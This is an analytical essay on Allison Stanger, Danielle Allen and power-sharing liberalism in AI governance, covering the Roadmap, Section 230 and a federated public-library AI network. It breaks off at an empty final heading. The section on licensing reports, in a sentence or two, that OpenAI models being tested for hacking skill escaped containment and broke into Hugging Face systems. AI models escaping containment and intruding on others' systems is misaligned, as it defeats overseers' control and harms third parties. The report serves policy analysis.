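# Allison Stanger and power-sharing liberalism in AI governance

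## What is power-sharing liberalism, and what does Stanger bring to it?

Allison Stanger is a political scientist at Middlebury College who studies how private technology firms came to hold public power. She proposes that many local civic institutions, such as public libraries, should run AI systems that connect through open protocols, so that no single company controls the whole network. She and her colleagues have drawn on power-sharing liberalism. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, named the theory and developed its main arguments, most fully in her book *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). Allen holds that a free society must protect people's share in governing as firmly as it protects their private rights. Stanger and Allen have co-directed GETTING-Plurality, a Harvard research network, and wrote "A Roadmap for Governing AI: Technology Governance and Power-Sharing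 Liberalism" (the Roadmap) with four co-authors. The Roadmap, which applies the theory to AI, came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in revised form in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025.

Stanger studied mathematics before taking a doctorate in political science at Harvard. Her book *One Nation Under Contract* (2009) dealt with the outsourcing of American power and foreign policy, so public work in private hands is a long-standing subject for her. *Whistleblowers* followed in 2019. Her next book, *Who Elected Big Tech?*, has been delayed. Stanger's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2024), written for a US House committee, gave the book's publication date as 2025, but it is now listed for June 2027.

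### Two kinds of liberty

In *Introducing Power-sharing Liberalism*, Allen (2022) defines liberalism as a commitment to government grounded in rights. Some of these rights, which philosophers call negative liberties, protect people in their private lives from interference with their person, property, conscience, speech and associations. Others, the positive liberties, let people help govern by voting, running for office or shaping the rules of their community.

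Allen objects that liberals of recent decades ranked negative liberties above the rights to participate. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Danielle Allen on Why Technocratic Liberalism Failed*, she said that as long as experts delivered enough prosperity and protected the negative liberties, nobody worried much about participation. She calls the rights to participate "non-sacrificeable". But she wants both sets of rights taken fully seriously, so a majority that voted away freedom of conscience would violate the theory as much as a benevolent technocracy does.

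Allen refuses the trade for two reasons. She told Mounk that policymakers who did not share power failed to see what globalization did to people's dignity, and resentment built up without their noticing. She also values agency apart from its results. In The New Republic's *For True Freedom, We Need Power-Sharing Liberalism*, she writes that the worst wrong of neoliberalism was ordinary people's loss of agency, worse than the transfer of income and wealth to the top one percent. Human beings want to steer their own lives, and prosperity without a say does not give them that.

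The two reasons do not carry equal weight. If participation matters because it warns rulers of harm, then a government of experts with very good surveys might do without much of it. Only the argument from agency implies that no amount of prosperity can replace participation, and it rests on a claim about what people most deeply want. Allen states this claim forcefully in her essays but does little to persuade a reader who would gladly accept prosperity without participation.

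Allen calls the kind of equality she wants "difference without domination." She accepts that people in a free society will differ in faith, taste, wealth and the company they keep, but she wants to stop those differences from giving some people control over others. A rich woman may own more than her neighbor, but she should not be able to use her money to decide what the legislature does to them both. In the 2022 essay, Allen explains non-domination as "non-monopoly" and applies it to the economy and social life as well as to politics. One of her examples is a Massachusetts ballot measure that gave small repair shops access to the data in customers' cars so they could keep competing with the manufacturers. Voters passed it by a supermajority, but corporate lobbying then stalled it for years.

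### The Roadmap's four propositions

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory in a chain of four propositions. According to the preprint, all six authors contributed equally, so Stanger shares authorship of the propositions, though the philosophy in them is Allen's.

It begins with the proposition that technology ought to advance human flourishing, which the authors use to argue against the view that consumer demand is enough to justify a product. Companies maximize profit, and chemical companies polluted water systems until regulators made them bear the cost. Developers of today's large AI models train them on writing and images scraped from the internet, and the people who made that material keep no economic or governing rights over it. The authors allow that consumer demand may be enough to justify a technology with minimal risks, but they want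 a stronger justification for a high-risk one.

They also argue that flourishing requires individual autonomy, which includes both negative and positive liberties. Their most useful observation about existing law is that AI rules tend to borrow from consumer protection and the ethics of research on human subjects. Both protect bodily safety, privacy and freedom from discrimination, but they offer little to someone who objects that she had no part in a decision.

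On this view, autonomy requires democratic governance because everyone lives under rules and norms that other people help to make, and a person with no chance to shape them does not fully direct her own life. Autonomy also requires a material base, because people without a secure place in the economy cannot use the freedoms they have on paper. The authors therefore conclude that technology should extend what workers can do rather than replace them. Allen, speaking for herself, puts housing first.

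Allen and her co-authors call everything after the opening proposition a corollary of it, but each step needs a premise of its own. A critic would probably first challenge the step from autonomy to democracy. One vote among many millions almost never changes a result, so a person's share in making national rules adds next to nothing to her control over her own life. A firm right to be left alone, or an easy way to leave a bad provider, might add a good deal more. Allen and her co-authors could best reply that a vote confers standing. People who live under rulers who owe them no hearing are dominated, however mild the rule, and the vote ends that domination even when it doesn't affect the result. This is a good argument, but it relies on equality and doesn't follow from individual autonomy alone.

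The framework also has a geographical limit. Allen and colleagues hope to help form a shared global vocabulary for governing AI, but they admit that the turn to positive liberties is "problematic" for non-democratic societies. The Chinese government, for example, could accept the proposition about flourishing and reject the rest. For governments that accept all the propositions, the authors derive six tasks, ranging from blocking harm to paying for the upkeep of democracy.

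### Who turns up

Mounk raised an old objection to participatory politics with Allen. He argued that the people who use new opportunities to participate tend to have more money, education and time than their neighbors, so they gain the most power. His example was housing, the issue where Allen has the most at stake. Residents of desirable places use environmental reviews and complaints about neighborhood character to stop new homes, and the people who would have lived in those homes don't take part in the decision.

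Allen accepts the example but blames the design of the process. She says a good process has to serve several values at once, and reformers in the 1990s and 2000s added consultation without asking whether decisions could still get made. Decisions are also often made at the wrong level. When a suburb rules on housing that affects a whole region, she argues, the power should move to a level that includes everyone affected. To give people time to take part, she suggests a day off for elections and job protection for employees who drop to three-quarters time for a few years to hold municipal office.

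Her 2022 essay offers a more technical device, quadratic voting. Each participant gets a set number of points, say 100, and casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² points. A participant could cast ten votes on one question or five votes on each of four. Because each additional vote on a question takes more points than the last, people have to rank their concerns, and a small group can win on the matter it cares about most. Colorado's legislature and Nashville's Metropolitan Council have used the method. But it only weighs the preferences of people who already vote, so it doesn't address Mounk's point about those who stay home.

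Of these answers, only the proposals about time address who is able to take part, and Allen offers them as ideas, without evidence that they would change who does. Her deeper reply is to concede the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's argument that every organization drifts toward control by a small elite. Her example is party primaries, which were once a democratic advance on backroom deals. In 2018 the Texas congressman Chip Roy won his party's nomination with votes from about 3 percent of his district's electorate. On her view, citizens therefore have to rebuild their institutions every couple of generations. This is realistic about politics, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can blame the failure of any participatory scheme on bad design or capture.

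### Digital sovereigns

Allen counts technology elites among the groups now capturing American politics, alongside the wealthy in general, radical right-wing activists and hyperpolarized party bases. Stanger focuses on the technology firms, which she calls digital sovereigns, private firms that exercise powers like a government's without a government's constitutional duties.

Stanger makes the case by historical analogy in "The AI Raj", a 2025 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom* reprints long extracts. On the last day of 1600, Elizabeth I granted the East India Company a charter to trade, set up posts and defend its commercial interests. By 1677 the company had the right to mint money for the Crown. By 1765, backed by a private army, it was collecting taxes from some 20 million people in Bengal,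 Bihar and Orissa. Each commercial success had become a reason to hand it another public function. Stanger thinks AI companies are following the same path much faster, and she names three ways this happens: control of information by algorithm, the use of critical infrastructure as a weapon, and cryptocurrency beyond public control. Her examples are Meta, the satellite network Starlink and World Liberty Financial, a Trump family crypto venture.

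Speed matters to her argument because a congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a company can change its software overnight. In a passage that The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reprints, she writes that by the time legislators understand a problem, they are studying an outdated version of it.

William Dalrymple, who has written four books on the East India Company, made much the same comparison in *The New York Times* in August 2026. But he held, as Common Dreams reported, that governments still have the tools to break up such power and lack only the courage, which is a more hopeful diagnosis than Stanger's. Stanger herself has used the company as a contrast as well as a parallel. In the summer of 2024, she wrote in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square* that the East India Company was an extension of the British state, whereas today's technology companies are multinational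 and answer to no one nation.

The earlier reading fits her main example better. "The AI Raj" relies heavily on the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk led in 2025, whose staff reportedly gained the ability to alter federal payment and Social Security records. A president granted that access, much as a queen granted the East India Company's charter, so the case is good evidence that governments give public power away and weaker evidence that firms take it unaided. The analogy also fits less well on force, because the Company had soldiers, while a person who dislikes a chatbot can close the account. Stanger answers in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) that users lose more by leaving than it seems, because they cannot move the history they have built up with one company's system to a rival's.

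When the Crown took over from the East India Company, Indians did not get a vote, which supports Allen's theory more than Stanger acknowledges. Anyone who cares about positive liberties therefore has to want more than a transfer of AI from companies to the state.

### Section 230 and the case for repeal

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government, but not companies, from restricting speech. Stanger builds her legal argument on that gap because much public debate now takes place on platforms whose owners and ranking algorithms determine who gets heard. Her best illustration in the 2024 essay is an experiment by a Twitter user who reposted President Trump's tweets word for word from a separate account. Twitter suspended that account but not Trump's.

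In her view, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 lets this go on. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. A newspaper that printed the same libel in a reader's letter would not have this protection. Stanger objects that the protection has come to cover recommendation algorithms too, so a company can choose what millions of people see without being liable for it.

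On 11 April 2024, Stanger told a House subcommittee that Congress should repeal Section 230. Reform might once have made sense, she argued, but generative AI had made repeal necessary. AI would automate the harms social media already caused, and platforms designed to hold attention were producing large amounts of poor data, which makes for poor AI. Her essay of that summer adds that events would move too fast for any new regulator to keep up. She was responding to a commission led by the legal scholars Lee Bollinger and Geoffrey Stone, which in 2022 had judged that repeal would be worse than the problems it was meant to solve. The commission proposed making platforms' legal immunity conditional on joining a supervised self-regulatory body. Stanger called that reasonable for its time but already out of date.

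In *Has Wired Given Up On Fact Checking?*, Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, had attacked an earlier article on the subject by Stanger and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. His Techdirt post on the testimony, *Congressional Testimony On Section 230 Was So Wrong*, is ruder and makes several objections, some much stronger than others.

He is right that Stanger misused the term "decentralized autonomous organization" when she applied it to the social networks Bluesky and Mastodon. The term refers to bodies whose members govern them by voting, often with crypto tokens. The mistake is embarrassing but changes little. He also accuses her of contradicting herself by complaining of both too much moderation and too little. That charge is mostly wrong, because her complaint is that companies apply their rules as they please, and the Twitter experiment shows too much and too little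 moderation at once.

Masnick's objection about the First Amendment is more serious. Stanger told Congress that after repeal companies would "need only uphold the First Amendment". Masnick replies that companies cannot do that because the amendment binds only the government, a point Stanger had made herself in her essay. The most charitable reading is that repeal would bring lawsuits, and judges would decide how far the Constitution lets the law punish a platform for what it spreads. They might, but those precedents would define a platform's defenses against people who sue it. They would not help users whom the platform had silenced, and Stanger's argument began with those users.

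Small hosts would also find it harder than large ones to survive lawsuits without Section 230. The law lets a judge throw out a weak case early, Masnick writes, while a full First Amendment defense can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Without it, hosts would face what he calls the moderator's dilemma. A distributor becomes liable once it knows about unlawful content, so the safe choices are to look at nothing or to delete anything that draws a complaint. Meta has the lawyers to cope with this, unlike the volunteers who run Mastodon servers. Stanger told the subcommittee that she was less worried about small operators because they can watch their own platforms more closely than giants can. That may help them moderate, but it would not cover their legal costs. The problem also affects her later work, because she now wants to build a network of small local operators.

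Stanger does not seem to have answered Masnick by name. The closest she comes is *Sunset and Renew*, written with Lanier and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, which addresses similar worries from the writer Cory Doctorow. It concedes a good deal. Stanger had told Congress in April 2024 that deleting twenty-six words was all it took, but *Sunset and Renew* calls repeal alone insufficient. It asks for an accompanying law that keeps protection for people's direct speech and removes it where a company's algorithm amplifies posts to hold attention. Lanier and colleagues think this distinction is easy to make, because companies openly sell that amplification as a product. If legislators could write it into law, Wikipedia and most small hosts would stay protected, and Masnick's strongest objection would lose much of its force. "Repeal and renew" would also be hard to distinguish from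 the reform that Stanger had said was too late.

Congress has not adopted the bipartisan draft that Stanger endorsed in 2024, which would have ended Section 230 on 31 December 2025. The law remained in force after that date, and on 18 March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark its thirtieth anniversary. Senators of both parties wanted to narrow the law's protections, as LaCasse reported in *Section 230 at 30*, but the chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed full repeal, arguing that frightened platforms would censor more. Daphne Keller of Stanford repeated the warning that smaller companies could not bear the legal costs that today's giants could.

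Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made an argument that weakens Stanger's reason for preferring repeal. Section 230 covers material that someone else provides. When a chatbot answers a question, the company has designed the model, picked its training data and tuned its behavior, so it is not a passive host for an active user. Carson asked Congress to state plainly that Section 230 does not protect such output, which Congress could do without changing the protection for users' posts. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute would keep the protection for platforms that meet conditions, including letting users take their social connections to a competitor. Stanger now asks something similar of AI companies. Her September 2026 essay is about who should build and govern AI systems, and it does not mention Section 230.

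## What did Stanger, Allen and their co-authors propose for governing AI?

Stanger's first detailed plan for governing AI was the Roadmap, which she wrote with co-authors. It assigned most of the work to government agencies and proposed new public powers over frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

Allen and Stanger wrote the preprint with Sarah Hubbard, Woojin Lim, Shlomit Wagman and Kinney Zalesne, and Omoaholo Omoakhalen joined as a seventh author for the 2025 journal article. The preprint has 16 recommendations, and the article has 17, according to its abstract. In the abstract, Allen and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that power-sharing liberalism suits AI better than the frameworks governments now use. They kept the six tasks that organize the plan. All the proposals, like the propositions behind them, are joint work.

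The work began in the GETTING-Plurality network, whose funders included the Omidyar Network Fund, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY, Harvard's Ash Center and Microsoft. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor, so it had a stake in how governments treated frontier labs. The preprint lists competing interests as "Not applicable." A license requirement can protect established companies from new rivals. But the authors also want antitrust enforcement and public computers that don't depend on private firms, and neither would obviously help Microsoft.

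### The bail example

Allen and colleagues sort the dangers of AI partly by where they come from. They distinguish capabilities risks, which come from what an AI system itself does, from interaction risks, which arise when the system interacts with other social or biological systems, such as a court or a teenager's developing mind. One of their examples is software that helps judges decide who should get bail.

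If developers train the software on records that reflect racial bias, its predictions will reinforce that bias. This is a capabilities risk, though in the safety literature "dangerous capabilities" usually means abilities such as helping to build a weapon. Over time, judges may also come to rely on the software and hand it more of their decisions, which would give the public less reason to respect the court's rulings and weaken the court as an institution. The authors call this an interaction risk, and it could arise even if the predictions were fair.

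The authors' general rules imply who would do what in the bail case, though the authors don't assign it to named agencies. State and federal agencies that enforce anti-discrimination law would deal with the biased predictions, and defendants could sue. Every agency would have an office with staff trained, technically and ethically, to work out how an AI tool had caused a harm. The software's makers would test it during training and before and after courts began to use it, and independent auditors would check those tests.

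It is less clear which institution should address judges' growing reliance on the software. Nobody can easily sue over it, because the slow loss of a court's standing does not injure any one defendant. The authors want regulators to consult experts in the affected field and then decide whether to restrict the technology or solve the problem some other way. Here the experts would presumably be court administrators and legal scholars, and a legislature might require judges to give written reasons whenever they follow a score. Legislatures and courts would have to do most of this work, because an executive agency has little power over how a judge reasons. Correcting the biased predictions could make the reliance worse, since judges have better grounds to defer to software that is accurate and fair.

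### The six tasks

Agencies that already enforce consumer, labor, health and anti-discrimination law would be mainly responsible for mitigating harm, using their existing powers and better-trained staff. Allen and colleagues borrow four risk levels from the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. A developer could declare its own product a minimal risk and seek a certificate from an industry-supported board. The AI Regulatory Body, a coordinating agency that Allen and colleagues want governments to create, would audit the board's catalog. Self-declaration is a weak point because a company with a borderline product will prefer the lightest category, so the scheme depends on frequent audits. The authors also want legislators to use tax credits or research funds to reward companies that let the public help design technology.

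They call the EU's list of regulated uses impressive but incomplete. They studied the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered high-risk uses such as screening job applicants but left the underlying technology mostly unregulated. It did little about harms from producing AI, such as bad working conditions and damage to the climate, and it failed to ban some dangerous uses of facial recognition. It also included no plan for dangers that might emerge as AI systems became more powerful.

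To detect and control emergent capabilities, the AI Regulatory Body would license labs working on models likely to have them. It would oversee the labs together with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, partly through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The Energy Department would also invest in public computing capacity so the government could run its own tests without renting machines from the companies it was testing.

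The proposals for blocking bad actors are the vaguest. Criminals can use AI to fake a voice and get into a bank account, find weak points in software, or design money-laundering schemes. Stanger, Allen and their co-authors ask for AI systems that outsiders can audit, an international exchange of information about security incidents, and more investment in security testing. They also want to redesign "the digital ecosystem" to make fakes harder to produce and easier to spot. They rarely say who should do this or what should happen to a company that refuses.

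The government's main power to promote public goods is its budget. Stanger, Allen and their co-authors complain that AI policy focuses too much on risk, and they want national research funding for benefits that commercial products may not deliver. Their examples include personalized learning, drug development and tools that help people recognize fraud by putting it in context.

These proposals require people whom governments do not yet employ. The authors want universities that train many scientists and engineers to build an expectation that graduates will spend part of their careers in national service. This expectation would have no legal force. The authors suggest scholarships and research money as incentives, but they don't estimate how many graduates would serve. They also want every public agency's AI staff to include people trained in ethics.

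Power-sharing liberalism most obviously influences the last task, strengthening democratic steering. The authors recommend nonpartisan primaries with ranked-choice or approval voting. In ranked-choice voting, people rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices. In approval voting, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Under either system, candidates benefit if a rival's supporters find them acceptable, so the authors hope for less vicious campaigns and less reward for flooding the internet with toxic content. They also want public and philanthropic money for civic technology such as Pol.is, an online tool that people in Taiwan have used to find points of agreement in large groups.

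### A new model's path to release

A frontier lab would need a research license to train a model intended to have abilities no earlier model had. The AI Regulatory Body would require the lab to meet security standards and to evaluate the model continually during training. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security could run independent evaluations on public computers. The regulator would then apply what the authors call gating criteria, the conditions the model must meet before release. Evaluation would continue after release, and existing agencies would take over in their own fields. For example, health regulators would deal with a hospital's use of the model, and labor agencies with an employer's.

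The licensing rule applies to models that someone anticipates will have new capabilities, but emergent capabilities are worrying largely because nobody anticipates them. A threshold based on computing power is cruder but easier to check. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used one for its reporting requirement, which the authors supported without proposing a threshold figure themselves. They also set no deadline for the regulator's decision and described no way for a lab to appeal it.

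Licensing the lab as well as controlling the release would cover dangers that arise before a model is released, an advantage that a later incident made clearer. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own models, they escaped from the environment meant to contain them and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the legal think tank LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A rule that applied only at release would have applied too late to prevent this. A license with security standards might not have prevented the escape either, but it would have covered the tests in which it happened.

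### Lab boards and foreign governments

The authors also wanted to change how the labs are run. Most of OpenAI's nonprofit board had recently lost their seats in a fight over its chief executive, and the authors doubted that a lab could serve both a public mission and private investors. They suggested strictly limiting investment, giving board seats to representative members of the public and regularly using citizen assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate before giving advice. They offered these ideas as experiments, and none of their 16 recommendations would require a lab to try one.

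Their proposals for a global agreement are also not among the numbered recommendations. Governments would promise not to be the first to use generative AI models against civilians or digital infrastructure, and they would permit "no unregulated release to open source." Once a developer has published a model openly, it can no longer control who uses or alters it. The proposal would allow open release under rules, but the authors do not specify them. Earlier in the preprint, they treat the safety of open models as unsettled and cite a Mozilla statement that openness makes AI safer, so the proposed rule takes a side in a dispute they have not resolved.

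They take as models for the institutions behind such an agreement the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets policy against money laundering. Members of an "IAEA for AI" would pledge not to be the first to use AI weapons against civilians and critical infrastructure in other countries. In return, they would keep sovereignty over the use of AI within their own borders. This may be the only bargain that autocratic governments would sign, but it fits badly with power-sharing liberalism because it would leave a government free to use AI to dominate its own people.

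### Does the plan reject a single regulator?

Allen and colleagues would leave most uses of AI to the agencies that know the field, and they reject the idea that one agency should handle every use. For frontier labs, though, the AI Regulatory Body would be close to a single regulator. It would grant the licenses, set the conditions for release, and coordinate the rest of the government's work on AI, while other departments would help it test models. Allen and colleagues are inconsistent about where to put this body, asking for a "free-standing" one in one passage and giving the job in the United States to the Department of Commerce in another.

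Some members of Congress have drafted a more centralized plan. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced and would have complete access to the labs' data centers. The Roadmap would give its regulator less power than that, but the regulator could still stop any frontier model.

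Such a body could favor the companies it knows best, or give in to a president who wants to punish one of them. *Society-oriented AI governance* warns that centralized authority is slow, creates bottlenecks and invites capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. It proposes putting government on an equal footing with companies and other groups in a largely self-regulating structure, while government keeps its authority over regulation and policy. By Allen's standards this could make matters worse, because companies would be the equals of government, the only party that voters can remove.

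The Roadmap says that its plan to move authority over technology from private individuals to public institutions succeeds only if "a self-determining democratic public" steers those institutions in turn. But most of the tools it proposes wouldn't act directly on the regulator. Ranked-choice voting may change who sits in Congress, but it gives citizens no direct say when the AI Regulatory Body decides whether a model can be released. Oddly, the Roadmap suggests seats for the public on the boards of private labs but none at the regulator. Online consultation comes closest to giving citizens a direct say, since an agency could use it before setting its conditions for release, but the Roadmap doesn't say that the agency would have to act on the results.

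Other writers have proposed more direct checks. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a "Madisonian" design that combines central oversight with distributed powers, including impact assessments that carry a local veto. A county could then refuse the bail software even if a federal agency had approved it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts from the fact that no organization controls the whole chain from model to computing power to deployment. It proposes several partly independent centers that watch one another, each with a power the others lack.

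These designs would spread power further than the Roadmap does. They suit bail software because the damage from one county's bad decision stays mostly in that county. They are less useful against a model that can do harm anywhere once one jurisdiction has allowed its release. This is probably the best argument for the authors' central license, but it applies only to a small number of very capable models.

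### What became of Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act

The authors built much of their American plan on Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies with very large amounts of computing power to report to the Commerce Department. It also directed the Energy Department to develop tools for testing models, and it set up a White House council on AI. The authors wanted to go beyond reporting and require a license. They also faulted the order for leaving out AI's effects on democracy.

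Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed another order that directed officials to revise or rescind AI policies that conflicted with his aims. The license the authors wanted no longer had a basis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes what remained, mainly voluntary commitments that the labs wrote and judged themselves. When the frontier lab Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could demand a justification.

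The revocation is awkward for the theory as well as the plan. Trump campaigned on repealing the order and won, so in one sense democratic steering worked. Allen and colleagues could fairly reply that one president issued the order and another revoked it, each acting alone, whereas an act of Congress would have involved more people and been harder to undo. But a healthy democracy may still vote against the regulation they think it needs.

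The EU's AI Act has lasted better. It became law in 2024 with separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which partly fills the gap the authors had found in the 2021 proposal. LawAI points out that OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 escape to the European AI Office as well as to the public. This is weak evidence that the law compels other companies to disclose incidents, because it is only one disclosure and OpenAI also publicized the incident. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, including software that assists judges, do not apply yet.

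In the United States, a regulator similar to the one Stanger, Allen and their co-authors proposed is under discussion again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest toward licensing, since it would require government approval before each release. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, a step toward the independent audits that Stanger and her co-authors wanted.

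Any bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opening for lighter rules, because the administration has said it wants a light touch. That description fits poorly with Hashim and colleagues' claim that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. An administration may oppose regulatory statutes and still want to decide, case by case, which models are released. Without a statute, labs and citizens have little basis for challenging its bad decisions.

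## What kind of AI system does Stanger now want, and is there evidence that it would work?

In a September 2026 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Stanger proposes that civil society institutions, above all public libraries, build and run their own AI systems. By then she no longer looked mainly to government agencies to govern AI. She treats the design of an AI system as a constitution because it settles who may use the system, who can change its rules and whether anyone can leave. She calls her design "the republican alternative" and never mentions power-sharing liberalism, though she writes that "the political theory is in hand."

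Stanger's essay keeps most of the theory of power-sharing liberalism without using the name. Her remark that a benevolent dictatorship is still a dictatorship repeats Allen's case against benevolent technocrats. Like Allen and colleagues in the Roadmap, she wants large public investments. The Roadmap also proposed a regulator to license frontier labs, but her essay proposes no such regulator. She wrote the essay alone, so it doesn't commit Allen or the other co-authors to this change.

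Stanger objects that one company trains the model, owns the machines it runs on and can rewrite the rules for users whenever it likes. Moving the model onto the user's own computer would not be enough. In May, Nvidia and Microsoft announced a chip that can run a 120-billion-parameter model at home, but Stanger points out that a vendor who writes and can revise the permissions is still in charge.

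### The four promises

The first promise, tiering, would require people to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with making a pathogen. Everything less dangerous would stay open to everyone. Stanger compares the check to a driver's license, which people use to prove their identity without having to pledge allegiance.

The privacy promise is that operators can prove what software their machines run without being able to read what users do on them. Engineers usually do this through remote attestation, in which a chip in the server signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the user's device sends data only if that fingerprint is on a public list. Stanger's example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which illustrates the technique well but is a poor example of her politics. Apple writes the software, designs the chips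 and runs the servers, and users have no say in what the software does, even though they can verify which program is running.

Federation would, in principle, give her that say. Email already works this way. Anyone can run a mail server, and servers can exchange messages because they follow the same published protocol. Stanger wants local stewards to run AI systems in the same way, each accountable to the community it serves. She doesn't specify what the systems would exchange. One library's system might search another's archive, much as libraries now borrow each other's books.

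Portability would let users take the context they have built up with one provider to another, as people now keep their phone number when they change carriers. But context is harder to move. Some of it is text, such as old conversations and notes on the user's preferences, which any other system can read. A provider may also have adjusted its model's weights to suit the user, and those adjustments are useless to a different model. A right to portability would therefore need a common format, and probably a duty on companies to keep context in it, but Stanger proposes neither.

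She nevertheless treats portability as the most important promise, because it turns the others "from principles of good governance into rights." She writes that a person who can leave is "a citizen" rather than a subject. If users cannot leave, an operator loses nothing by breaking its promise on privacy, so they have to rely on its good intentions.

Portability, though, only gives people a customer's power to leave. Many citizens will never leave the place where they live, but they have a vote there, which is what Allen means by a positive liberty. Portability is closer to a negative liberty because it protects people from a bad operator without giving them a share in running a good one. It also needs federation, since the right to leave helps little if every alternative is just as bad. And it does nothing for the people whom tiering protects, who might be harmed by a system they have never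 used. By the standards of power-sharing liberalism, federation is a better candidate for the promise that matters most.

### A Kami in the county archive

The federation would consist of small AI systems called Kami, short for Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence and also a Japanese word for a spirit that belongs to one place. The idea comes from Audrey Tang and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green, the director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. A Kami serves a defined community, has limited computing power and reach, and expires unless the community renews it. In *Civic AI*, Tang and Green contrast this with one powerful system built to govern everyone.

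Their framework draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's work on the ethics of care. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, presents it as a complement to existing safety methods rather than a replacement. The project's Civic AI site already lists data portability among its aims. Stanger adds tiering, a home in the public library and a budget.

In Stanger's example, a county historical society keeps a Kami trained on a century of deeds, land surveys, newspapers and taped interviews. A resident tracing her grandmother's farm asks it questions at a library terminal, and each answer cites the box and folder that hold its source. When she notices a photograph with the wrong date, her correction goes into the archive for later readers. Stanger contrasts this with Wikipedia, where human page views have fallen while AI crawlers' bandwidth use has risen 50 percent.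 The Kami's charter lasts three years. Unless the society's board votes to renew it, the Kami shuts down, but the archive stays.

The example is attractive, but it leaves the society with some hard jobs. Someone has to check corrections, which is easy with a photograph and harder when two families disagree about where a farm ended. Stanger wants every error to be reversible, so a bad correction could be undone, but a volunteer would still have to spot it. The board also votes on renewal, so if a few retired enthusiasts run the society, they will decide for the whole county. This is Mounk's earlier objection about who participates.

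A historical society can't train a large language model from scratch, so it would have to adapt someone else's, as Tang accepts. In Tang's description, a Kami runs on an ordinary laptop and keeps its memory, identity and record of sources there, while the language model is a replaceable part. People without a good enough laptop can rent a model from a provider that keeps none of their data. This is a sensible way to avoid depending on any single supplier. It gives the community control over the records and the rules, but leaves training to whoever can afford it. A person who wants help with a tax return or a computer program would probably still use a frontier lab's model.

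### Why libraries, and at what price

Stanger once thought universities should set up the new system. She changed her mind because leading universities now rely on frontier labs for computing power and research credits, which makes it hard for them to write rules that bind those labs. She calls this a conflict of position, meaning that it would arise even if everyone involved were honest. (Microsoft was among the funders of her own Harvard network.) She would keep universities as technical advisers.

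Libraries appeal to her because people trust them and because they already work as a kind of federation. The United States has roughly 9,000 public libraries with 17,000 outlets. Each library is run locally, but they share catalogs and lend across systems without a company in control. She would extend the model to community foundations, union locals, tribal nations and congregations.

Public libraries fit the term "civil society" only loosely, because they usually depend on taxes and local officials often appoint their boards. An objection similar to the one she raises about universities could therefore apply here. If the network relied on Congress for most of its money, it would struggle to adopt rules that Congress disliked.

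Stanger estimates that a founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. The full network would need $50 billion to $75 billion of public investment over five years. She puts the annual public cost at about 2 percent of the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies may spend on infrastructure this year. The exact range is 1.4 to 2.1 percent, so her figure is close to the upper end.

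The inputs are harder to check, because Stanger offers her full derivation only on request. If a Kami can run on a laptop, computing should account for very little of the $10 million. Presumably most of it would pay for staff, digitizing records, security and the shared protocols. Staff and security cost money every year, and she gives no figure for costs after the fifth year. If the full sum covered all 9,000 libraries, each would get between $5.6 million and $8.3 million for the whole period, but she doesn't say how many institutions she has in mind.

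She thinks philanthropy could pay for the founding group. For *AI and Democracy*, a study for the Packard Foundation, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 people who work on the subject, many of them at foundations. They wanted funders to coordinate better and to keep supporting civic technology after the early stage, until it reached scale. Philanthropists may well have a billion dollars for this, but they don't yet seem organized to spend it on one network.

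### What happened in Taiwan

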